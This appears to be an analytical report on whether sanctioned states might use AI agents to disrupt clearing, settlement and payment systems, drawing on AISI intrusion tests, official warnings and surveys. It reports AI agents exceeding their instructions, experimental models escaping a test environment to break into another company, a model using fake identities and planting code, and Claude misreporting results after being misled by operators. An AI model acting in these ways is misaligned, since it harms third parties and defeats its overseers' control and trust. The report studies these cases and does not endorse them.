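| Export payments delayed | about $30 billion | about $6 billion |
| Revenue lost to lower prices | $7 billion | $7 billion |

Changing currencies reduces the delayed payments by about four-fifths but does not lessen the slump. Russia would still sell oil into a weaker world economy, and China, its largest customer, would lose export orders from the West. A state can escape this indirect loss only if it stops trading with the rest of the world as well as using its payment systems. North Korea is much closer to that position than Russia.

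Sanctions also weaken the threat of further sanctions, because a bank already cut off from SWIFT cannot be deterred by the threat of being cut off. Russia still had several banks on SWIFT after the first round in 2022, so it still had something to lose, but the EU has since added many more banks to its list.

The frozen reserves, by contrast, give Russia a reason not to attack. If it thinks it has a one in four chance of recovering €190 billion, its claim is worth about €48 billion. An attack that investigators traced to Moscow could easily reduce that chance to zero. Confiscation would remove this restraint, because Russia would then have nothing at Euroclear to recover. Russia could still fear other consequences, such as military retaliation, but Western governments would lose some of their influence over its behaviour.

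### Whether attacks rise with tension

*Cyber threats to financial stability in a complex geopolitical landscape* (Klaus and Wendelborn, 2025), published by the European Central Bank, compares the number of state-sponsored cyberattacks from 2008 to 2024 with indices of geopolitical risk and economic policy uncertainty. It uses a public database of cyberattacks and covers the four main countries behind state-sponsored attacks and seven of the main targets. Attacks tended to be more frequent when either group faced greater risk or uncertainty.

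The evidence is thinner for the attackers than for the targets, because the indices cover only two of the four attackers. State-sponsored attacks of all kinds also count equally, and most of them steal data. Governments want more information about their enemies during a crisis, so the number of attacks could rise even if no state had become more willing to disrupt anything.

Publicity may also explain part of the pattern. The database draws on public sources such as newspaper reports, while the index of geopolitical risk measures how often newspapers write about wars and threats of war. Suppose a state carries out 100 attacks every year. In a quiet year, journalists and investigators expose 30 of them. In a tense year, they look harder and governments are more willing to name a culprit, so 60 become public. The recorded number doubles although the number of attacks hasn't changed. Klaus and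 Wendelborn caution that the database probably doesn't represent all attacks, and that attackers can often plausibly deny responsibility.

A review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes the stronger claim that in periods of high tension, campaigns can be "timed around sanctions, major negotiations, or other geopolitical events". But it cites *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), which studied how losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack spread from one company to another and didn't test whether campaigns are timed this way.

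They identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly, and used supply-chain data to find these companies' customers. In the 2021 revision of the paper, they estimate that the customers lost at least $7.3 billion in profit, about four times what the eight companies reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Many borrowed from their banks, which allowed them to maintain investment and employment through the disruption.

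The study of NotPetya by Crosignani and colleagues is good evidence that an attack can do more damage to bystanders than to the companies it hits, but a study of one attack can't show whether attacks become more common when tension rises. They describe NotPetya's timing as partly luck, because it relied on a tool that another group had leaked two months earlier. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, so what changed in 2017 was that a better means of attack became available.

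The OECD is more careful elsewhere in the review, where it says that incidents "may move in parallel" with geopolitical risk in some periods. It thinks most incidents in the G7 countries were probably for financial gain, and it warns that higher counts may partly reflect better reporting. It also says that attacks by "hacktivists", politically motivated volunteers, often coincide with sanctions announcements and summits. That is plausible, since they want attention, but most of these groups can do much less damage than a state.

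Other research has a similar limit. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) found that conflicts often coincide with campaigns by state-linked hackers, but acknowledges that the cause of an attack is difficult to establish. *Visualizing hybrid threat dynamics* compares records of cyber incidents with records of armed conflict, and focuses on trends and correlations.

Even a reliable correlation between sanctions and attacks would have several possible explanations. A war can cause both, as it did in Ukraine in 2022. Attacks can also lead to international sanctions, as North Korea's thefts have, according to the security company Silobreaker. A better test would compare disruptive attacks by sanctioned states with those by similar, unsanctioned states in similar conflicts. But there are too few such states, and too few known disruptive attacks on finance, for the result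 to mean much.

### Retaliation in Iran and Russia

Iran's attacks on American bank websites are the best evidence that sanctions can provoke retaliation. The attacks began in December 2011, became almost weekly in September 2012, and overlapped with the toughest sanctions Iran had yet faced. They began three months before SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks, so the disconnection can't explain why they started, though it may have contributed to their escalation. Iran also had other grievances. The United States and Israel had reportedly sabotaged its nuclear programme with malware, and the group that claimed the attacks said it was protesting against a film that insulted Islam.

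The sanctions on Russia in 2022 were a larger test. That April, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that malicious cyber activity could increase. According to *Impact of State and State Sponsored Actors on the Cyber Environment* (2022), some criminal groups had pledged to support Russia's government and threatened to retaliate on its behalf. In June 2023, pro-Russian hackers said they would soon attack Europe's banking system, including SWIFT. The European Investment Bank's website had problems a few days later, but SWIFT kept working.

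More than four years after the freeze, there is no public case of Russia disabling a major Western system. This counts against the idea that severe sanctions quickly lead to such an attack. However, Russia may have had the motive but needed its hackers for the war in Ukraine.

Iran's inaction in 2026 is weak evidence of what a similar government with better means would do. Iran had a strong motive and few ties to Western finance to restrain it, but its internet connections had nearly collapsed.

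### Evasion, lawsuits and theft

Sanctioned states have mostly looked for ways to keep trading and recover money. Russia sells oil through a fleet of tankers with obscure owners and settles most of its trade with China in yuan and roubles. Some Russian companies have also used A7A5, a crypto token tied to the rouble, which was used to transfer tens of billions of dollars within about a year of its launch in 2025. Evasion can be difficult. Many Chinese banks, for example, became reluctant to handle Russian payments after the United States threatened them with sanctions in December 2023. But evasion brings in revenue, unlike an attack on a clearing house.

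Russia has also retaliated in kind against foreign investors. It holds some of their money in restricted accounts, and Russian courts have ordered the seizure of assets belonging to Western banks. Euroclear's clients have had roughly €16 billion of assets stuck in Russia. Seizing assets like these gives Russia money and bargaining power, and Russia doesn't need to hide it.

North Korea has fewer legal assets abroad to protect than Russia, yet it has mostly stolen from the financial system rather than disrupting it. Even a country with hardly any stake in the system can therefore prefer to exploit it.

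This record is better evidence of what states do while these alternatives work than of what they would do without them. If the United States and Europe closed most routes for evasion, a sanctioned government would have less to lose by attacking. For now, Russia has a particular reason to want Euroclear to survive, because it is asking courts to award it about €200 billion and can collect only if Euroclear still has the money and accurate records of whom it owes.

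## What AI agents have done in tests and in real intrusions

AI agents have become much better at breaking into computer networks over the past year. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models of late 2025 completed about a third of a simulated attack on a company. By July 2026, one model was completing the whole attack in eight out of ten attempts. No AI agent is publicly known to have stopped a clearing house, a securities depository or a central bank's payment system.

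### The 32-step test

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

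AISI has tested other models on the same network, some jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, quotes the result for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's documentation.

| Model | Date | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attempts |
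|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 8 of 10 |

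The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate. It is based on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI first tested an early internal version. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version.

An agent that fails most of its attempts may need only a small gain in reliability at each step to succeed in most of them. If it has the same chance *q* of completing each step, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *q*^32. A 96.3% chance per step gives a 30% chance of finishing, and 99.3% gives 80%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones.

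AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a small computing budget, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed all of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use these tasks to measure its limit.

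Cost is unlikely to deter a government. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices.

### A better defended network

The Last Ones is a small network with weak security, and its designers planted a route through it. AISI has since built harder tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. It imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

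AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and AISI admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it (Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show the models' capabilities but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

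OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The second condition comes close to full autonomy, although a person might still name the target.

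OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts monitored the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke into a test version in 29 hours. That version lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

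Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI chose easier targets or gave the model more time and computing power. Either way, Astra can defeat some strong defences, but not reliably.

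### Active defenders

AISI's original test network has no security staff watching for intruders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real attack, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 30% chance if the defenders shut it out after its first failure. A government that needs surprise may therefore want a much more reliable agent than a criminal gang that can move on to another victim.

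*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested agents on networks with decoys and other defences. The agents completed a fair number of the tasks, but their results varied between runs, and they fell for decoys and left warning signs. The study predates the Astra models, but Irregular's September tests suggest that stealth was still a weak point. Astra's average success rate was 52% on short detection-avoidance challenges and 100% on short network-attack challenges.

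Defenders can use agents as well. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one AI agent attacked a simulated company while another defended it, both using Opus 4.6. In at least one set-up, the defender kept the attacker from reaching any of its targets. A defender controls its own network, but this is an advantage only if it is allowed to act quickly. A payment system's operator might not want an agent to disconnect computers without asking, because a mistake would itself cause an outage.

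Zero Energy shows that agents can get past better security without a planted route, which AISI's earlier results left in doubt. It does not show how well agents would do against the experienced staff of a large market operator, who know what normal activity looks like on their systems.

### A Chinese espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its Claude models to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out the evidence. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It says these included intrusions at technology companies and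 government agencies, but mentions none at a financial institution.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, then left it to look for weaknesses, break in and sort through what it found. They approved the main decisions, such as when to start an attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

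Outside researchers objected to the word "autonomous". Some doubted that the attackers could have got so much more out of the model than security professionals did, and others complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence for them to check. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had greatly overstated how fast the AI made requests. The company has an interest in the story because it argues that defenders need Claude to stop such attacks. However, admitting that spies had misused its product was also bad publicity.

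Much of the disagreement is about what the percentage means. The share of work is a poor guide to who was in charge, because ten minutes spent deciding whether to attack can matter more than four hours spent carrying it out. People picked every target and could stop the operation at several points, but they did not direct the individual steps. That puts the campaign at the third of the four levels of autonomy described at the start of this report.

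Claude also made serious errors. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A spy can discard a worthless file, but a government planning a disruption might act on a false report that its agent was ready. The models in AISI's latest tests are about a year newer and could not have finished the tests by merely claiming success, but they may still misreport their work when nobody can check it.

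### Attacks since then

In February 2026, Google reported that state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using its AI models to research targets, write convincing messages and help with programming. In most of this activity, people still ran the operations and used AI as a tool. The largest theft attributed to a state since then is North Korea's theft of $6.3 billion from Binance. Ordinary automation could explain how fast the thieves laundered the money, so this is not a clear case of an autonomous agent either.

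*Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that two governments have also said attackers used AI against them. Britain's prime minister said so about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Canadian government about attacks on its digital infrastructure. The use of AI doesn't show that a state was responsible, since criminals can use the same tools.

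Attacks of all kinds seem to have become more common. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (BNN Bloomberg, 30 November 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to breaches, insure against them or sell related technology. Most had seen a dramatic rise in October, which many put at between 30% and 100%. Guy Segal, the head of the Israeli company Sygnia, said his company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

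These figures are rough because some companies compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. The companies also sell protection against the threat they describe, but they have little reason to invent a shortage that makes them turn away paying customers. Kobie notes that not every security company agreed with their account.

The shortage could affect finance even if the attackers are ordinary criminals. After the attack on ICBC's New York brokerage, for example, BNY reportedly wanted outside certification before reconnecting it. Large financial firms often pay in advance for priority help, but smaller ones may have to wait, which would also delay their customers and counterparties.

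### From an office network to a market's core systems

Breaking into a market operator's office network is not usually enough to stop the market, because operators tend to keep the computers that clear and settle trades separate from those their staff use for email. An agent that controlled the office network would still have to find a way into the clearing and settlement systems. After the 2010 intrusion at Nasdaq, the company said that the intruders had reached some of its servers but not its trading systems.

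Clearing and settlement also run on specialist software that outsiders cannot download. AI models learn much about common programs from public code and manuals, and AISI's and OpenAI's tests mostly use such programs. An agent attacking a private system has less to learn from and no copy to practise on. A human intruder has the same problem, but might hire a former employee.

Even an intruder who reached the records would find it hard to hide a change for long. In the netting example, if someone cut the CCP's record of C's debt to A from 80 to 8, A's own books would still show 80, and A would probably complain that day. Firms compare their records with those of CCPs and depositories, partly to catch ordinary mistakes, in a process called reconciliation. Reconciliation might not prevent a disruption, however.

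Staff are another obstacle because they can telephone a customer, stop a suspicious process or settle trades by hand. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, banks blocked or questioned most of the forged orders. AISI has also reported that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions in tests, so a government could not be sure that an operation would stay within the limits it set.

An attacker can disrupt a single firm without overcoming all of these barriers, as criminals did with ransomware at ION and ICBC's brokerage. The exchanges and CCPs around those firms kept working. The barriers protect the market's central systems better than they protect some of the companies connected to them.

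The International Monetary Fund thinks that buffers of this kind may erode as AI improves, and some test results support this. OpenAI's system card describes a test of how well models can work out what unpublished software does without seeing its source code. Given four tries, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. An agent would first have to obtain a copy of an operator's software, but keeping the source code private offers less protection than it used to.

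AISI has also tested models on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The early version of Mythos Preview never reached the specialised part because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first. The later version completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that agents can sometimes get from ordinary computers to specialised ones and operate them, although a cooling system is very different from a securities depository.

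Several barriers can weaken together. If an agent had to pass four independent barriers and had a 50% chance at each, it would pass all four about 6% of the time. If its chance at each rose to 80%, that figure would rise to about 41%. Nobody has published such figures for a real market operator. Even an agent that passed every barrier might not cause a long outage, because the operator's staff could still restore the system.

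### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model. The bank JPMorgan Chase was one of the first partners.

Anthropic then began releasing its strongest models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes Claude Fable 5, which is for general use and has blocks on dangerous cyber work, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners. In September the company replaced them with versions 5.1, which it described as its strongest released models yet on cyber tasks.

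OpenAI follows a similar policy. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned in August that Astra might reach the Critical level. Before the release, OpenAI said that a group of testers would be the first to use Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Anyone can now use Astra with the normal safeguards, and a limited set of organisations can use it for more defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked for working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw, which defenders use to judge how urgent the flaw is, Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with the normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

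Anthropic's safeguards have improved. Automated attempts to talk its models into simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. A public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced no method that worked in general and only two that worked for a single task. But a state's hackers may be more patient and skilled than the contestants. They could also steal a trusted organisation's account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its planning. Its planning also covers a major intrusion into international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses.

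A state can avoid these restrictions by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor its use, withdraw it or ban a user, and skilled users can remove most of its safeguards. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best restricted ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for much of 2025.

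The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is consistent with that. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, slightly more than Opus 4.6 had managed five months earlier, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The hardest part of another test, on exploiting software flaws, was gaining full control of the target program. Kimi K3 never did so in 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

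If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a freely available model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for the recent jumps in capability, so catching up could take longer. Restricting the strongest models therefore probably gives defenders months, perhaps more, to repair their systems. The restriction matters most for a country like North Korea, which is unlikely to build a leading model itself but can download a freely available one. China has its own AI companies, and its government might get access to their best models before the public does.

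### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same abilities help defenders, whose agents can search their own systems without having to avoid detection. AISI gave its engineers two weeks to use several models to look for faulty settings in a copy of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra also wrote repairs for the flaws it had found. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed every task in a set covering finding, analysing and repairing flaws.

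Results from outside the AI companies are less encouraging. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 real coding tasks that involved fixing a flaw. Compagna (2026) reports that the program worked properly after 59.8% of the attempts, but only 19% passed the security checks. Endor Labs sells security products, and its tasks differed from OpenAI's. Still, a repair that leaves the flaw in place may be worse than no repair if the owner believes the problem is gone.

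Once a repair is written, the software's maintainers also have to check it, and then every user has to install it. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into because some computers might still be unprotected. In October 2026, researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some European governments took sites offline, BNN Bloomberg reports. The governments did this because defenders had found the flaws faster than they could fix them.

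Market operators have a particular reason to install security patches slowly, because an untested patch may stop their own market. Updates caused both the CrowdStrike crashes of 2024 and the T2 outages of summer 2026. But weeks of testing leave a known flaw open to attackers. AI can shorten the testing, but someone still has to decide when the new version is safe enough to run.

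## Official warnings, surveys and scenarios

The conflict between repairing software quickly and testing repairs properly is also central to the most serious official warning of 2026. The ESRB, the EU body that monitors systemic risk, issued it on 7 July. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that the ESRB's board rated systemic cyber risk as "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March. Other authorities gave similar warnings during the year. They broadly agree that AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper, but say much less about whether a state would use it against clearing or settlement.

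### Why the ESRB thinks attackers are ahead

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) is a short legal text. Most of its reasoning is in a longer ESRB report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The report uses data up to 1 June, so it covers Claude Mythos Preview but not the stronger models that followed.

The ESRB concludes that attackers have a "decisive short to medium-term advantage". It expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, as it says earlier technologies did. It says these benefits will probably arrive gradually "over the next few years".

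AI gives defenders less time to repair software flaws. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually gives the software's maker about 90 days to repair it before telling the public. Attackers then used to need days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, but the ESRB says AI can now do this in minutes or hours. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them roughly where the flaw was. Banks and market operators can't speed up their repairs as much, because they have to test any change to a critical system.

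The number of flaws is also growing. Suppose an operator can test ten repairs a week and usually receives eight. If AI raises the number received to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week. The operator must then leave known flaws unrepaired or install repairs it has barely tested. The ESRB cites the 2024 CrowdStrike update as an example of what a faulty change can do. AI could therefore cause more outages even if no attack succeeded.

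The ESRB also worries about shared suppliers. Suppose three banks each have a 5% chance of a serious disruption in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three are disrupted in the same year is about 1 in 8,000. If the only cause is a flaw in software that all three use, that chance rises to 1 in 20, even though each bank's own risk is unchanged.

The ESRB considers market infrastructures particularly vulnerable to this kind of stress because they are hard to replace. That is a good reason to expect an outage to do more harm, but it doesn't make a break-in more likely. In its report, the ESRB offers no evidence that CCPs or depositories are easier to break into than banks. It argues that smaller and poorer institutions will struggle most, because many security costs are the same whatever a firm's size.

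The ESRB also fears that a foreign government could use access to the models as leverage over the EU. Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. When the report was written, Anthropic had suspended access to its newest models, citing US export controls. Such leverage would resemble the power that sanctions give a government over a payment network, and it would require no cyberattack.

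### Scenarios without probabilities

An appendix to the report describes three hypothetical scenarios in order of severity. In the mildest, criminals and some state-linked groups steal from small banks and crypto firms. In the next, highly capable states spy on large banks and financial authorities.

In the most severe scenario, a state obtains an advanced AI model while EU institutions have nothing comparable. It uses the model to disrupt several payment, clearing and settlement systems at once, and spreads false information to increase public alarm. It also leaks the model, so that criminals and activists join in. The EU's financial sector suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

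The ESRB presents all three scenarios "without any implied likelihood" and says they are not predictions. The severe outcome also depends on an assumption that the operators' contingency arrangements can't absorb the attack, so the scenario is useful for planning but is not evidence that those arrangements would fail.

The ESRB lists "second-tier" cyber powers as the attackers in the disruption scenario and the most capable states as the spies. This fits the public record of state operations, but the scenarios were presumably written with knowledge of that record, so the match is not independent evidence.

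Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of emergencies worth preparing for, includes a worst case in which a sophisticated attacker overwrites core data in the financial system, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances might withdraw their money in large numbers.

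None of the accidents and criminal attacks described earlier destroyed the records of who owed what, so there is no good precedent for how long such a recovery would take. DTCC aims to restore its core clearing systems within two hours, compared with "years" in the British scenario, but DTCC's target is for repairing a disruption rather than rebuilding lost records, and the scenario is deliberately extreme. As The Record describes it, the scenario doesn't depend on AI or on the attacker being a state.

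### Which attackers the other authorities have in mind

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August it released a letter that Andrew Bailey, who chairs it, had written to the G20's finance ministers and the heads of its central banks. The FSB (2026) said Bailey's most immediate concern about advanced AI was its effect on cyber risk. He urged banks, market infrastructures and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

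The letter marks a change in priorities. Bailey's previous two concentrated on matters such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. The new letter is only two pages long and also covers borrowing by investors, so it has little room for evidence. The FSB's press release on the letter treats the war as a cause of inflation and market stress and doesn't mention attacks by states.

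Part of Bailey's concern was that AI models might attack without being told to. *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says* (Cooban, 2026) describes two incidents from that summer. OpenAI said some experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's system. AISI said an Anthropic model had used fake identities during a test and tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic replied that the test conditions were "deliberately permissive". A disruption that began this way would not be state-directed, although the affected firms might at first suspect a state.

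In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger is scale. AI lets attackers find and use familiar kinds of flaws faster and in more places, and a weakness in widely used software can then affect many institutions at once. Adrian and colleagues treat the newest models as part of a longer trend, not as the only cause for concern. The views are their own and not necessarily the IMF's.

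Adrian and colleagues mostly write of "adversaries" and "attackers", without separating states from criminals. This suits their purpose, since a clearing house needs many of the same defences against both, but it is less helpful for judging what a state would do.

*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls the new models a "game changer" because they reduce the skill, time and money needed for a sophisticated attack. Yong also expects the models to help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents.

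The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It singles out progress in AI agents and open-weight models, along with the difficulty of controlling agents. The ECB warned the same month that increasingly agentic AI could raise the scale, speed and sophistication of attacks, according to Tronco's *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026).

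The Bank of England said in December 2025 that international tension made cyberattacks more likely, according to Commons (2025), in *DM BRIEF*. Verena Ross, chair of the EU's markets regulator ESMA, made a similar point in April 2026 and added that AI could make attacks faster, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

These statements are much stronger evidence of capability than of motive. Only the ESRB describes a state using AI to stop clearing and settlement, and it declines to say how likely that is. The others support the narrower conclusion that anyone who wanted to attack the financial system would find it easier than before.

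### What the surveys asked

Four surveys from 2026 show how worried central banks and financial firms are.

| Who answered | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 central banks | Over 70% thought losing the country's largest payment provider for a day would threaten financial stability to a critical or significant degree |
| The same 25 central banks | 92% said offline payments were unavailable or available only in limited or proprietary forms |
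| 45 central banks | More than two-fifths reported an increase in cyberattacks over the past year |
| Financial firms in Britain | 88% expected AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years |
| 57 firms active in Britain | Respondents remained confident in the stability of the financial system |

The survey of 25 central banks, published on 1 December, came from OMFIF, a think tank for central banks, and the German company Giesecke+Devrient. If every bank answered both questions, at least 18 were worried about a day-long outage and 23 had little or no offline capacity. Giesecke+Devrient sells payment technology, including for offline use, so it has an interest in the finding on offline capacity.

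The outage question covers the severity of an outage, not its likelihood or cause. A country's largest payment provider might be a card company rather than the system that settles payments between banks. The T2 outage of February 2025 lasted a third as long as the one in the question, and the trouble at Iran's banks in 2026 was intermittent. Neither is enough to tell how a large open economy would cope with a full day without its main provider, so the central banks' concern is reasonable.

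Offline payments would help people buy food during such an outage. They would do little for the share and bond markets, because many services sold as offline only record the payment and still have to clear and settle it later, as Tronco explains. In 2024, Federal Reserve staff found no fully offline digital payment system in use.

The survey of 45 central banks by the publication Central Banking counts those that reported more attacks, but doesn't show how serious the attacks were or who was behind them. The 88% comes from research by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That figure combines "moderate" and "high", which can mean different things to a bank's security team.

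The most reassuring answer comes from the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), whose respondents included banks, investors and CCPs. They answered between 19 January and 16 February, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the result is poor evidence of what they would say now.

### How far to trust official judgement

Banks and market operators give supervisors confidential information about incidents and weaknesses, including attacks that failed. In July the Bank of England set up a forum where financial institutions with access to advanced models share information with regulators and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Business Quarter reports. The ECB asked large banks to send it plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks by 31 October, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). If supervisors learn that operators are less well protected than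 the public believes, they have good reasons not to publish the details.

Officials have also acted on their concern in private. Tronco recounts that days after the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. Such a meeting takes senior people's time and political attention, so it is a slightly better sign of real worry than a paragraph in a report.

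Most of the evidence the authorities cite for what AI can do is public, and they rely on the same evidence. The ESRB and IMF staff both use AISI's test on a simulated company network. The ESRB also says it based its warning on its own report. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities then backed the warning, as Regulation Tomorrow notes, but they are represented at the ESRB.

Bailey chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, so the two institutions' warnings aren't independent either. UK Finance (2026), a trade association, summarised the Bank's July report as saying that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. The FSB (2026) used the same phrase to summarise Bailey's letter in August. All five warnings are based on the same few tests, so they are weaker evidence than five independent warnings would be.

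The authorities also depend on the companies that make the models. The IMF note has a box on Mythos Preview and an annex listing Anthropic's documents about it. Some of the note's evidence on real attacks comes from CrowdStrike, which reported that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they controlled to another. CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, but it also sees many more intrusions than the IMF does. The ESRB was assessing models to which European institutions had little or no access.

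In its report, the ESRB acknowledges "limited data on the real-world application" of the models and explains in a footnote that a "fully automated" attack need not be autonomous from beginning to end. In its warning, it omits that explanation and describes models "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks". Someone who reads only the warning could think the evidence in June was stronger than it was. In later tests, two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated network, which brings the evidence closer to the warning's description.

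Institutional incentives can lead authorities to overstate or understate the threat. An authority that fails to warn of a crisis will face more criticism than one that warns of a crisis that never comes. The ESRB also used its announcement to call for more European expertise and "strategic autonomy", which a severe threat helps to justify. But central banks know that frightening people can cause withdrawals, so they are cautious about describing the financial system as vulnerable.

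The best sceptical argument is based on what attackers have done so far. If AI has cut the time it takes to build an attack from weeks to hours, a surge in newly disclosed flaws should lead to a surge in attacks that use them. At the start of September, Martin, the journalist who wrote The Record's article on Bailey's letter, observed that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more fixes, but that attackers were not yet exploiting the new flaws widely.

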